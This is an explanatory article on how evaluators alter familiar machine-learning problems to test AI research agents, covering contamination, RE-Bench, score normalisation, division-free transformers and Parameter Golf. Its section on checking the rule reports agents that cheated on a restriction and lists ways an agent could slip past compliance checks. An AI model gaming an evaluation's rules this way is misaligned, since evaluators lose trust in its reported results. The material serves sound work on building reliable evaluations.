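# Altered objectives and unusual constraints as a source of new machine learning tasks

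## How a familiar machine learning problem is altered into a new task

An altered task is a familiar machine learning problem whose rules an evaluator has changed so that known solutions no longer work without modification. Evaluators use these tasks to test whether an AI system can do machine learning research. The system is usually an agent, meaning a language model running in a program that lets it edit code, start experiments and read the results. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a test of this kind is the main evidence on whether the model could take over the work of a research team at Google.

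Good test problems are scarce. A language model has probably read the answers to the well-known ones, while a wholly new research problem takes a long time to devise and has no record of what a good score would be. As a compromise, an evaluator can keep a well-known problem's data and past results but change its rules, for example by banning certain operations, capping training time, or scoring speed instead of accuracy.

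Many of the examples below have the same base problem, the training of a small language model. Such a model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every possible next token. Cross-entropy measures how badly it does so. It is the average, over N tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

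L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Validation loss is this average on text that the model did not see in training. An optimizer is the rule that turns the model's errors during training into changes to its weights, the numbers that make up the model. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or multiplication, and researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOPs.

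The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small GPT-2 model as quickly as possible to a validation loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) restates this target as a probability: the model must assign a probability of at least exp(−3.28 × 10,485,760) to the first 10,485,760 tokens of the validation text. This is equivalent to a geometric mean probability of at least e^−3.28, or about 1 in 27, for the correct token.

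### Direct and indirect contamination

A high score means little if the agent remembered the answer. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* that agents can reproduce public solutions to well-known challenges, from training or by looking them up during the test. According to the software vendor Tessl, OpenAI made a similar complaint about SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. OpenAI said the code and its release notes are public and much discussed, so developers struggle to keep them out of training data.

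The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by up to 8% when researchers faithfully re-created a mathematics benchmark with new questions, which gives one measure of the damage from contamination. The benchmark used short questions with single answers, so the figure is not an estimate for research tasks. The survey predicts that contamination will have the largest effect on those tasks, because tests of reproduction and discovery take their targets from published papers.

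METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, distinguishes direct from indirect contamination in its April 2026 analysis of the speedrun. Contamination is direct if the task's own solution was in the training data. Code for nearly every speedrun record is public, so a model trained late enough may have been trained on the winning script. Contamination is indirect if the training data lacked the solution but included the ideas it needs, in papers or in other people's code.

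Evaluators have several defences against the direct kind. METR suggests starting the agent from the latest record, so that it gains nothing by recalling earlier ones. For its own suite of research tasks, *RE-Bench* (2024), METR password-protected some of the solution files and asked readers not to publish unprotected copies. *MLS-Bench* (2026) switches off web search and uses as a baseline the strongest established method that its makers could reproduce, so a remembered method is unlikely to beat it.

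Rewording the request only partly prevents an agent from reusing a known solution. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) takes real code changes and rewrites them as requests in everyday language, so an agent cannot find the original discussion by searching for the wording. The paper acknowledges that a model may still have seen the code itself in training.

Changing the rules guards against memorized solutions better than rewording does, because a memorized solution may now break a rule or score badly. It does much less about indirect contamination, which METR calls harder to rule out. Whether that is a defect depends on the purpose of the test. Human researchers have also read the literature, so an evaluator measuring how much agents will speed up ordinary research has no reason to deprive them of it. But contamination is a problem when the test is meant to show whether agents can produce their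 own ideas, since a good score may come from remembering papers.

### The parts of a task

Five parts of a task can vary more or less independently: the starting code, the parts of it that the agent may edit, the operations it may use, the budget, and the score. In the speedrun, the starting code was a GPT-2 training script that took 45 minutes on eight H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre GPU. Contestants may edit nearly everything except the streams of training and validation tokens, but they may not use a few compiler settings. The budget is the eight GPUs, and the score is the time to reach a loss of 3.28. Because the loss varies between runs and a single run can meet the target by luck, Jordan also asks for enough repeat runs to show that the average loss meets it at p<0.01.

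Changing only the starting code is enough to make a different task. According to METR, contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes between May 2024 and March 2026. An agent that starts with the 45-minute script can gain a great deal by adding published improvements, while one that starts with the 1.43-minute script has to improve code in which dozens of people have already made the easy gains. Goldie and colleagues vary the starting code by supplying either a working baseline or an empty function with only its inputs and outputs specified. They report that agents given full implementations in an earlier benchmark resorted to adjusting hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), and that starting from empty files can be too hard to yield any useful signal.

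The speedrun's optimizer track narrows what contestants may change. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the model, data and architecture stay fixed, and contestants may change only the optimizer and related settings such as the learning-rate schedule and the initial weights. They are scored on the number of training steps instead of minutes, so a slow calculation carries no penalty. Muon, an optimizer that came out of the speedrun, adjusts each update with a matrix calculation that it only approximates. Jordan notes that the exact method (a singular value decomposition) would have made Muon too slow to be useful, but on the optimizer track that slowness would not affect the score.

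Limits on allowed operations range from small to drastic. One RE-Bench environment prohibits division and exponentiation, which ordinary language models use throughout. The speedrun has a milder limit. In January 2025 a contributor reached the target in 2.77 minutes, against an official record of 2.99, by replacing the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) with one that needed little more than half the vocabulary. Jordan judged the run interesting but outside the rules, which require the tokens to stay the same. The token rule was therefore binding rather than slack, meaning that it changed which solution was best.

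Which limits matter depends heavily on the budget. *NanoGPT Slowrun* keeps the base problem but fixes the data at 100 million tokens of FineWeb and lifts the limit on time and compute, and the lowest validation loss wins. The speedrun record of early 2025 used 730 million tokens, in a contest that gave entrants no reason to conserve data. The Slowrun's organisers consider large models with heavy regularisation (measures that discourage a model from memorising its training text) and compute-intensive optimizers acceptable, though both would be a handicap in a contest judged on training time.

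The score is the remaining part. Loss per token depends on how the tokenizer cuts up the text, so it cannot fairly compare two models with different tokenizers. Bits per byte can, because it spreads the same quantity over the bytes of the raw text:

bits per byte = (L / ln 2) × (number of tokens / number of bytes)

A loss of 3.28 per token, at an average of four bytes per token, equals 1.18 bits per byte. An evaluator who scores in bits per byte can let the agent redesign the tokenizer, which makes a run like the one Jordan excluded a legitimate entry. Goldie and colleagues offer three scores for the same code: final performance, the energy needed to reach a set share of the baseline's performance, and the time needed to reach it. They also test the finished algorithm on held-out datasets, creating the test code only after the agent has stopped work. Algorithms often did worse on these datasets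 than on the ones the agent had used to develop them.

Their software, DiscoGen, assembles tasks from such parts automatically. For a field with m editable modules, d datasets and b variants of the underlying setup, the number of possible tasks is

N = 2 · 3 · b · (2^m − 1) · (3^d − 2^(d+1) + 1)

The 2 stands for the two kinds of starting code and the 3 for the three scores. The factor 2^m − 1 counts every choice of editable modules except the empty one. Each dataset can be used for development, used for testing or left out, which gives 3^d arrangements, and the remaining terms remove those that lack a development set or a test set. Six modules, four datasets and one variant give 18,900 tasks. Goldie and colleagues put the total across all its fields at around 100 billion configurations, but many of these differ only slightly, perhaps in a single test dataset, and could well have the same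 best solution.

### RE-Bench

METR built its suite, RE-Bench, by hand and on a much smaller scale. It has seven environments, each a self-contained research-engineering problem that Google DeepMind describes as taking a person several hours. For each environment, METR gives a starting score, achieved by the supplied code, and a reference score, achieved by its official solution. The table shows the underlying quantities where METR reports them. METR does not sort the environments by which part of the problem was altered, and some would fit more than one category.

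| Request | Altered part | Score (start → reference) |
|---|---|---|
| Make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing its behaviour | Score: time in place of quality | Log of running time (272 s → 94 s) |
| Speed up a GPU kernel that computes running totals | Score: time, for code in the Triton language | Log of running time (4.76 ms → 1.6 ms) |
| Repair a language model whose token embeddings are in scrambled order | Starting code: a damaged model | log(loss − 1.5) (loss 10.5 → 2.8) |
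| Build a text-prediction model without division or exponentiation | Allowed operations | log(loss − 1.5) (loss 7.64 → 4.6) |
| Predict the best model width and number of training steps for a run of 5×10¹⁷ FLOP | Budget: experiments of at most 10¹⁶ FLOP | Loss at the predicted setting, combined with the error of the predicted loss (0.24 → 0.84) |
| Turn GPT-2 small into a chatbot by reinforcement learning | Budget: a very small model | Win rate against two other versions of GPT-2, with a language model as judge (0.54 → 0.85) |
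| Get GPT-3.5 to solve programming-contest problems in Rust | Editable parts: only the prompts and the surrounding program | Share of 175 unseen problems solved (0 → 0.13) |

A kernel (second row) is a small program that runs one operation on an accelerator such as a GPU. Embeddings are the lists of numbers a model uses to represent its tokens, so scrambling their order gives each token the embedding of another.

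The base problems are all ordinary. People speed up training scripts and fine-tune chatbots every day. Predicting the best settings resembles what a laboratory does before an expensive training run, except that METR limits experiments to at most a fiftieth of the target's size.

Outside users of the suite alter it further. Google DeepMind left out the chatbot and Rust environments, which need internet access, and gave Gemini 3 Pro 16 two-hour attempts at each of the others. For most environments it then estimated the best score that 16 attempts would produce. It used the average in the settings-prediction environment, because the agent cannot see its own score there and so could not pick its best attempt. Two laboratories that report a RE-Bench score may therefore have run different tasks under different budgets.

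The suite has also become easier for newer models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses a larger collection of tasks that includes RE-Bench, and METR acknowledges there that relatively few of them are still too hard for the newest models. In the data in Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* entry, Claude Opus 4.6 has a pass rate of 97%.

### From raw results to a common scale

Seconds, losses and win rates do not add up. To combine them, evaluators place each result between the starting score b and the reference score c:

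normalised score = (r − b) / (c − b)

Here r is the agent's result. An agent that changes nothing gets 0, and one that matches the reference gets 1. The formula works whether higher or lower results are better, because the signs cancel.

Suppose an agent cuts the fine-tuning script's running time from 272 seconds to 150. METR scores the logarithm of the time, so the starting score is 5.61, the reference score is 4.54 and the agent's score is 5.01. The normalised score is (5.01 − 5.61) / (4.54 − 5.61), or 0.56. Without the logarithm it would be 0.69. The logarithm makes every halving of the time worth the same amount, about 0.65 here, which leaves more of the score for later gains, which are usually harder to find. A time of 60 seconds would score 1.42. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, uses the same formula and likens its scale to RE-Bench's, but it caps scores at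 1 and raises negative ones to 0.

An agent's score depends heavily on the reference solution. METR's official solution to the Rust problems solves 13% of them, so an agent that solved 26% would score 2, and a perfect one 7.7. In the chatbot environment, a perfect win rate would score only 1.48. Without a cap, averaging scores across the suite rewards agents most for succeeding where the reference solution was weak.

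Other benchmarks give the same scores different meanings. AIRS-Bench, a suite of 20 tasks from recent papers, supplies no starting code and, as *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) explains, sets 1 at the best published result. *MLS-Bench* sets its strongest baseline at 0.5. An agent that only reproduced the best known method would therefore score 1 on AIRS-Bench and 0.5 on *MLS-Bench*. In *OWE-Bench*, a score of 1 represents an estimate of what current technology can attain, and the paper warns that the scores give only a rough comparison of the remaining room for improvement.

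### Three meanings of "novel"

People who call an altered task novel may mean only that its exact solution is not public. This is the easiest kind of novelty to achieve, because a locked solution file or an unusual rule is enough as long as nobody publishes an answer. It prevents direct contamination but not indirect contamination.

A stronger claim is that nobody has published the combination of techniques the task needs, though each technique has been published. Prime Intellect's experiment on the optimizer track shows agents working on this sort of problem. Over two weeks, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex made about 10,000 training runs. Claude Code got down to 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for the human baseline. Its winning script was a new combination of two published optimizers, SOAP and a Muon variant called Contra-Muon, with settings tuned to suit them. A contributor to the speedrun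 had already made Contra-Muon public, and Claude Code found it only because a restart led it to read newer submissions to the contest.

Prime Intellect's two runs show that the human baseline could be beaten with published techniques, however new the winning script was. The strongest claim, that the task needs an unpublished technique, therefore does not hold here. In the version where every idea had to pass a novelty check, neither agent improved on the baseline. That experiment was informal, by the company's own account, and used models from spring 2026.

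METR's history of the speedrun supports this. Its analyst sorted all 77 records by the source of their main idea, with help from Claude Code. Ideas taken directly from a paper or library account for a speedup of 6.7 times, ideas adapted with significant modification for a further 3.0 times, and ideas invented in the speedrun for 1.6 times. These factors multiply to the total speedup of 31 times, up to rounding. Most of the progress on this base problem came from using published work.

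The line between a new technique and a new combination of existing ones is blurry. METR counts an embedding method from record 62 as invented, but also describes it as combining a 2017 hashing idea with ideas from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Muon is a clearer case of invention, but it is no longer unpublished and has since been used to train large models such as Kimi K2. A technique is therefore novel only relative to a date, which for an agent with web access is the day of the run.

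The claim that a task needs an unpublished technique is also the hardest to establish. An evaluator would have to show that no combination of known methods reaches the required score, and the only direct evidence is a long record of failed attempts by capable people and agents.

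## Restricting the operations a model may use

METR bans division and exponentiation in one RE-Bench environment, where the agent has to build a text-prediction model from a limited set of elementary functions in the PyTorch programming library. The ban is awkward for the agent because the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, uses both operations in every layer.

METR measures the model's loss on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is the exponential of the loss and roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would produce the same loss. The starting code's loss of 7.64 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2,080, and the 4.6 of METR's solution corresponds to about 100. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports a loss of 3.10 on OpenWebText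 for the ordinary GPT-2 small, a perplexity of 22. The gap can't be attributed to the restriction alone, because OpenAI trained GPT-2 for much longer than an agent can train a model in a few hours. The losses also may not be comparable, because METR's label for the environment contains "mlm", which usually stands for masked language modelling, in which a model fills in hidden words instead of predicting the next one.

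### Where a transformer divides and exponentiates

A transformer keeps a vector of numbers, called activations, for each token and updates it layer by layer. In each layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately.

| Part | Formula | Forbidden step |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | a row of a learned matrix | none |
| Layer normalisation | γ(x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β | square root, and division by the result |
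| Attention scores | sⱼ = q·kⱼ / √d | none, if the code stores 1/√d as a constant |
| Softmax | wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₘ) | exponential and division |
| Attention output | Σ wⱼvⱼ | none |
| Residual connection | x + f(x) | none |
| Feed-forward network | W₂h(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ | depends on the activation function h |
| Output scores | Wx | none |

In the normalisation formula, x is one token's vector, μ and σ² are the mean and variance of its entries, γ and β are learned, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query q, a key k and a value v, and d is the number of entries in q.

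A ban on division matters where the model divides by a number it computes from its input, as softmax and layer normalisation do. If the divisor is known in advance, the programmer can multiply by a stored constant instead. For example, if d is 64, multiplying by 0.125 replaces dividing by √d, which is 8. A mean can be computed the same way, by multiplying the sum by a constant.

An activation function is a simple curve applied to each number separately, without which a stack of linear maps would collapse into one. Several popular ones contain exponentials:

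sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

tanh(x) = (e^x − e^−x) / (e^x + e^−x)

GELU(x) = (x/2)(1 + erf(x/√2)), where erf is a scaled integral of e^(−t²)

The feed-forward network is easy to adapt, because ReLU(x) = max(0, x) needs only a comparison and its square needs one more multiplication. Zimerman, Baruch and colleagues (2023) work under a similar restriction in *Converting Transformers to Polynomial Form for Secure Inference Over Homomorphic Encryption*, and they treat activation functions as already solved by earlier work. They found softmax and layer normalisation harder, partly because each output depends on a whole vector of inputs.

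### Attention without softmax

Softmax turns a token's scores into positive weights that sum to one, so the attention output is a weighted average of the values. A permitted replacement is

wⱼ = (1/L) · max(0, q·kⱼ/√d)

where L is the number of tokens in the sequence. If all training sequences have the same length, 1/L is another stored constant.

In *Replacing softmax with ReLU in Vision Transformers* (2023), Wortsman, Lee and colleagues tested this formula on transformers that treat an image as a sequence of patches. It matched or nearly matched softmax for the same amount of computing. They justify the factor 1/L by noting that softmax weights sum to one and so average 1/L. ReLU leaves scores at about their original size, so without the factor the weights would be about L times too large. But they call this motivation brief and admit that they do not know why the factor improves accuracy.

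Suppose there are four tokens, d = 4, and the query's dot products with the keys are 4, 2, 0 and −2. Multiplying these by 1/√d = 0.5 gives the scores in the table. Each value is a single number here.

| Token | Score | Value | Softmax weight | ReLU weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 0.644 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 20 | 0.237 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 30 | 0.087 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | 40 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Output | | | 15.07 | 10.00 |

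Both methods favour the first token, but the ReLU weights sum to 0.75. Adding 2 to every score would leave the softmax output at 15.07, while the ReLU output would rise to 50, more than any of the values. Subtracting 3 from every score would again leave the softmax output unchanged, but the ReLU output would be zero. The ReLU version therefore doesn't compute an average, and the size of its output depends on the size of the scores.

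The output of plain ReLU attention also depends on the length of the input. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) points out that repeating the whole input doubles the output, although the average of the values stays the same. In the example, the output would go from 10 to 20 unless the programmer changed the constant from 1/4 to 1/8. *Softplus Attention with Re-weighting Boosts Length Extrapolation in Large Language Models* (2025) reports nearly equal losses for softmax and its substitutes at about a thousand tokens, but the ReLU versions performed notably worse on longer sequences. An agent that trains and tests at one fixed length can ignore this weakness.

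Zimerman and colleagues tried this kind of attention on language, using a six-layer model and WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Without a length factor, the weights exploded early in training. A factor of 1/√L worked best, whereas Wortsman and colleagues had found roughly 1/L best for images, so an agent would have to tune it. With a suitable factor, perplexity rose only from 18.98 to 19.07 with six layers and from 16.89 to 16.98 with twelve, an increase of about 0.005 in loss in both cases. These models still had ordinary layer normalisation.

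Two details of the usual code also need changing. To stop a model from using later tokens, programmers normally set those tokens' scores to minus infinity, which softmax turns into zero weight. Zimerman and colleagues instead multiply the weights by a grid of zeros and ones, which works with any activation function. Wortsman and colleagues also normalised the queries and keys in their main experiments, and this normalisation requires the forbidden division. Removing it made little difference at the model sizes they tested, though they warn that it may matter in larger models.

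*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) places ReLU in a family of methods that apply some function to each attention score and scale the result by a power of the sequence length. Another member, polynomial attention, uses powers of the scores and allows negative weights. Applying no function would be simpler, but it reduced accuracy in experiments by Wortsman and colleagues.

### Normalisation without division

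Layer normalisation keeps activations at a steady size, without which training tends to become unstable. The simplest permitted replacement clips them:

y = γ · clip(αx, −1, 1) + β

Here α is a single learned number per layer, and clip sets values below −1 to −1 and values above 1 to 1. If the list of primitives has no clip function, a model can compute it with ReLU: clip(z, −1, 1) = max(0, z + 1) − max(0, z − 1) − 1.

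The idea comes from Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*. They plotted the inputs and outputs of layer normalisation in trained models and saw S-shaped curves, nearly straight in the middle and flattened at the ends. They then replaced layer normalisation with tanh(αx), where α is learned. Tanh breaks the rule, but they also tested the clip, under the name hardtanh. In a mid-sized image classifier, the clip reached 82.2% accuracy, against 82.5% for tanh and 82.3% for layer normalisation. With no flattening, training collapsed after reaching 61.0%. Without α, accuracy with the clip fell to 80.7%. During training, α stayed close to one divided by the standard deviation of the activations, so multiplying by α roughly replaced the division that the model was no longer allowed to perform.

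In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) later searched for better curves and found that good ones are centred near zero, bounded, responsive to small inputs and always rising or always falling. The clip meets all four conditions, and with an added learned shift it matched layer normalisation at 82.3%. Their best curve, based on erf, reached 82.8% but contains an exponential.

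Clipping can erase differences between activations that layer normalisation preserves. For example, layer normalisation turns the activations (1, −1, 2, 10) into (−0.48, −0.96, −0.24, 1.67), and gives the same result if all four are ten times larger. The clip with α = 0.5 gives (0.5, −0.5, 1, 1), so the last two entries, which differed by a factor of five, become equal. If the inputs are ten times larger, it gives (1, −1, 1, 1). The same α has to work for every token that passes through the layer, including unusual ones. Clipping also limits only what enters attention or the feed-forward network, so the sum that the residual connections carry from layer to layer can keep growing.

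The language model experiments tested tanh, not the clip. Zhu and colleagues trained models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and found training losses within 0.01 of those with ordinary normalisation. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2 on OpenWebText and got a loss of 2.97 with tanh and 2.94 with layer normalisation. Both groups had to tune the starting value of α for language models, which was rarely worthwhile elsewhere. If the clip behaves like tanh here, as it nearly does on images, the ban on division raises the loss by a few hundredths.

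Baroni and colleagues go further and replace the standard deviation with a fixed number, so that only a linear map remains. They start from a trained GPT-2 and remove one normalisation step at a time, with further training in between, because removing them all at once ruins the model. The final loss was 0.07 higher for GPT-2 small, and 0.03 higher for the largest GPT-2, than after the same further training with normalisation left in. On The Pile, a more varied collection of text, the largest model without normalisation had a mean loss of 130, against 2.44 for the original, but a median of 1.09, against 1.01. A very small number of passages caused almost all of the increase in the mean, which is the kind of failure to expect when nothing rescales extreme activations.

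Choosing the initial weights carefully is also allowed, since it adds no operation to the model. Zhu and colleagues tested two such methods on the same image classifier. Fixup reached 77.2% accuracy and SkipInit reached 74.1%, both well below the accuracy with clipping.

With N for the clipping layer and A for ReLU attention, a whole permitted layer is

u = x + A(N(x))

output = u + W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · N(u) + b₁) + b₂

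The published results suggest that each replacement reduces performance only slightly, but they come from different models, and the two replacements might interact badly. ReLU attention produces outputs of unpredictable size, and a model with both replacements also lacks the layer normalisation that would have corrected them.

### Who else works under this restriction

METR wanted to rule out memorised answers. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, METR's Neev Parikh gives the example of a model that can implement a language model because it has seen so many tutorials. The ban rules out the tutorial solutions, which use softmax and layer normalisation. But a permitted solution may still have been published, because some researchers may routinely work under a restriction that others find strange.

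Homomorphic encryption is a case in point. It allows a company to run its model on a customer's data without being able to read them. The customer encrypts the text, the company computes on the encrypted numbers, and the customer decrypts the result. If Enc encrypts and Dec decrypts, the scheme has special operations ⊕ and ⊙ for which

Dec(Enc(x) ⊕ Enc(y)) = x + y

Dec(Enc(x) ⊙ Enc(y)) = x · y

Most homomorphic encryption schemes offer only addition and multiplication, so a model has to consist of polynomials. Zimerman and colleagues describe theirs as the first polynomial transformer. *Power-Softmax* (2024), a later paper on the same problem, describes their substitute for softmax as a scaled ReLU. If so, it is much the same formula that Wortsman and colleagues had published two months before them for a different purpose.

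Their restriction is stricter than METR's in that they must approximate ReLU too, because it involves a comparison, which is not a polynomial. But the restriction applies only when a customer uses the model. They train on unencrypted data with ordinary operations, add a penalty that keeps activations within a narrow range, and then swap in polynomials. They found no good substitute for layer normalisation in language models. Batch normalisation, which divides by constants once training is over, failed completely, so they kept layer normalisation and approximated the inverse square root. The finished models had perplexities of 19.89 with six layers and 18.91 with twelve, and most of the increase over the originals came from the final swap to polynomials.

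Interpretability researchers, who study how a trained model computes its answers, work under part of the restriction. Dividing by the standard deviation makes each component's effect depend on all the others. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) describes this as a long-standing hindrance to interpretability. Baroni and colleagues report that a common estimate of how much one attention head contributes to a prediction was off by 49% on average in GPT-2 small, and exact once they removed the normalisation.

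Before using a restriction, evaluators can check whether another field routinely works under it. Searches should use that field's terms, because looking for "language model without division" could easily miss papers on polynomial transformers, softmax-free attention or HE-friendly architectures. If such a field exists, its papers are a likely source of indirect contamination, and the evaluator should compare the field's restriction with the planned one to see how much an agent would still have to work out.

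By this test, the restricted-architecture environment is less novel than it looks. The attention half of a solution was public in 2023, before METR released RE-Bench in 2024. The other half, a clip that replaces normalisation, appeared in March 2025. An agent trained on recent papers may therefore know both halves, while one from 2024 had to find the second in older and weaker methods or invent it. Combining the two and making the result train within a few hours may still be new. An evaluator could avoid overlap with published work by choosing an arbitrary rule that no field uses, such as requiring every matrix to have a prime number of rows, but this would hardly change the best solution. Restrictions that do change it often exist already, because hardware, cryptography or the needs of analysis impose them.

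### Checking the rule

Agents do not reliably follow a restriction just because it is in their instructions, so an evaluator needs to check compliance automatically. In *Can You Train a Computer?*, dimitrisp reports that two agents asked to build a working computer out of a plain transformer both cheated at first.

One approach is to have a program read the agent's code and reject any call to a function that is not on a permitted list. A list of forbidden functions is much weaker because the same operation can be written in many ways. Division, for example, can be done in PyTorch with `reciprocal`, `rsqrt`, `softmax`, `layer_norm` or matrix inversion, and in Python with `/` or `x ** -1`. Overwriting the forbidden functions so that they raise an error has the same weakness.

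Inspecting the computation graph catches more violations. The evaluator runs the model on a sample input, records every elementary operation, and compares the record with the permitted list. This exposes a division inside a helper function whose name doesn't suggest one. It can still miss operations in branches that the sample input did not trigger, and arithmetic done outside PyTorch. For example, if the agent's code converts an activation to a Python number, computes its reciprocal there, and multiplies the result back in, some recorders will show only multiplication by a constant.

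METR's summary of the rule names division and exponentiation but leaves several readings open, and no check can settle which is right. Tanh contains exponentials, yet PyTorch provides it as a single function. If the list allows tanh, an agent can use the layer of Zhu and colleagues unchanged. Squaring is exponentiation when written `x ** 2` but multiplication when written `x * x`. This matters for published methods such as BPMax, which *CGF-Softmax* (2026) describes as replacing the exponential with a fixed power of the shifted score and the denominator with a fixed number. BPMax complies if the power is written as multiplication. Table lookup is another gap, because a language model needs it to fetch token embeddings. *A Survey on Private Transformer Inference* (2024) reports that some encrypted systems also use lookup for softmax, and an agent could do the same by storing a table of exponentials.

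The rule also has to specify when it applies. Training normally uses softmax in the loss, and the common optimizer Adam divides by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, so a ban on all division would restrict the loss and the optimizer as well as the architecture. If the rule covers only the finished model, an agent may train with ordinary layer normalisation and remove it afterwards, as Baroni and colleagues did.

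The widest gap is that permitted arithmetic can imitate the forbidden kind. An exponential is nearly a large power of a number close to one:

e^x ≈ (1 + x/1024)^1024

Ten successive squarings compute the right-hand side. For x = 2 the result is 7.375, against a true value of 7.389. Division yields to Newton's method, which improves a guess y for 1/a by repeating

y ← y(2 − ay)

The softmax example above required dividing by 11.475. Four rounds starting from 0.05 give its reciprocal as 0.0871, correct to four decimal places. With these two procedures an agent can rebuild softmax from multiplication and subtraction, and a similar iteration rebuilds layer normalisation. For encrypted text, *THE-X* (2022) also replaces the reciprocal, using a small neural network trained to imitate it.

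These imitations work only over a limited range of inputs. In trained models with pointwise attention, Zimerman and colleagues found variances between 1 and 10⁹. If Newton's method started from a guess that was safe for the largest variance, it would need nearly thirty rounds to reach the right answer for the smallest. The researchers therefore trained the model to keep its variances low before they approximated anything. An agent could do the same or accept the slower training.

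If the evaluator accepts such imitations, the restriction barely constrains the agent, which can write its own exponential and reciprocal and then copy a standard transformer. Forbidding them requires the evaluator to judge which polynomials count as approximations of division. A limit on consecutive multiplications, like the one used in encrypted computation, would be easier to check. Every encrypted multiplication adds noise, and the setup used by Zimerman and colleagues allows nine in a row before a slow refreshing step. An evaluator could set a similar limit for each attention block and check it on the computation graph. Ten successive squarings alone would exceed a limit of nine, while ReLU attention would fit comfortably.

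## Fixing the time, compute, data or size of the model

A budget is easier to enforce than a ban on operations, because an evaluator can time a run and measure a file. But it produces a new task only if it binds. Suppose that a solution x has loss L(x) and uses an amount r(x) of some resource. Under a budget B, the agent has to

minimise L(x) subject to r(x) ≤ B

Let x* be the best solution when the resource is unlimited. If r(x*) ≤ B, the budget is slack, since x* remains the best allowed solution. If r(x*) > B, the budget binds and the agent needs a different solution. An evaluator can judge how tightly the budget binds by raising B a little and seeing how much the best loss falls.

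Most tasks limit several resources at once, and a good solution uses more of the plentiful ones to save the scarce ones. For example, running the same layer twice saves memory but takes more time, so it may help when memory is scarce but would usually hurt when the goal is to finish fastest.

### Parameter Golf

OpenAI's contest Parameter Golf limited both size and time. According to OpenAI's published terms, it ran from 18 March to 30 April 2026, and contestants had ten minutes on eight H100s to train a language model on FineWeb. The training code and compressed weights together had to fit into 16,000,000 bytes. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Parameter Golf*, group the contest with the NanoGPT speedrun.

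A rough calculation shows that the size limit keeps the model well below the size that would make the best use of the available compute. Training takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second, and if a small model uses a fifth of that, eight of them perform about 10¹⁸ FLOPs in ten minutes. A common rule of thumb for using compute efficiently is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, which gives a model of about 90 million parameters. Stored as 32-bit numbers, its weights would take up 360 million bytes, over twenty times the limit. A model with 16 million parameters could process about 10 billion tokens in the same time, or roughly 600 per parameter, well past the point where adding parameters would have helped more than adding tokens.

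OpenAI's baseline was already close to the size limit, so contestants could not simply make it bigger. According to *parameter golf*, a documentation site for the contest's code, the baseline had nine layers, vectors of 512 numbers and a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, and took up 15.9 million bytes after compression.

The score is bits per byte on a fixed validation text, so models with different tokenizers can compete. Written as a sum over the tokens t₁, t₂ and so on of a text of B bytes,

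bits per byte = −(1/B) Σ log₂ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

For example, a model might split the ten bytes of "the kettle" into "the", " ket" and "tle", and give these tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.01 and 0.25. Their losses are 1, 6.64 and 2 bits, so the model scores 9.64 / 10, or 0.96 bits per byte. A second model gives "the" the same probability, but its tokenizer keeps " kettle" whole, with a probability of 0.0025, which is 0.01 × 0.25. It also scores 0.96, as it should, because it gives the whole text the same probability. Its loss per token is higher, at 3.34 nats against 2.23, only because it averages over two tokens instead of three.

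The difference between loss per token and bits per byte matters in the contest because many contestants changed the tokenizer. Paudel and Sheshappanavar report that tokens average about 2.4 bytes with the baseline's vocabulary and 3.7 with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. The baseline's score of 1.2244 bits per byte therefore equals a loss of 2.04 per token, while the contest's best verified score of 1.058 would equal 2.71 with the larger vocabulary. Ranking the two by loss per token would put the better model second. leon2k2k2k notes in *Parameter Golf* that a model with no knowledge, which gives each of the 256 possible bytes the same probability, scores exactly 8 bits per byte.

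### Fitting more model into the file

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to one of a small number of values. At b bits per weight, 16,000,000 bytes hold 128,000,000 / b weights:

| Bits per weight | Values a weight can take | Weights that fit, before code and compression |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | about 4 billion | 4 million |
| 8 | 256 | 16 million |
| 6 | 64 | 21.3 million |
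| 4 | 16 | 32 million |

Because this contest limits the size of the saved file, rounding the weights after training makes room for a larger model. In a contest judged on training time alone, file size would not matter and rounding would only make the predictions worse. Paudel and Sheshappanavar report that going from eight bits per weight to six freed about 4 million bytes, which contestants used for two extra layers and 50% wider feed-forward networks. Rounding below six bits seems to have hurt predictions more than the extra weights helped, since entries whose weights could take only two or three values did worse on average than the rest.

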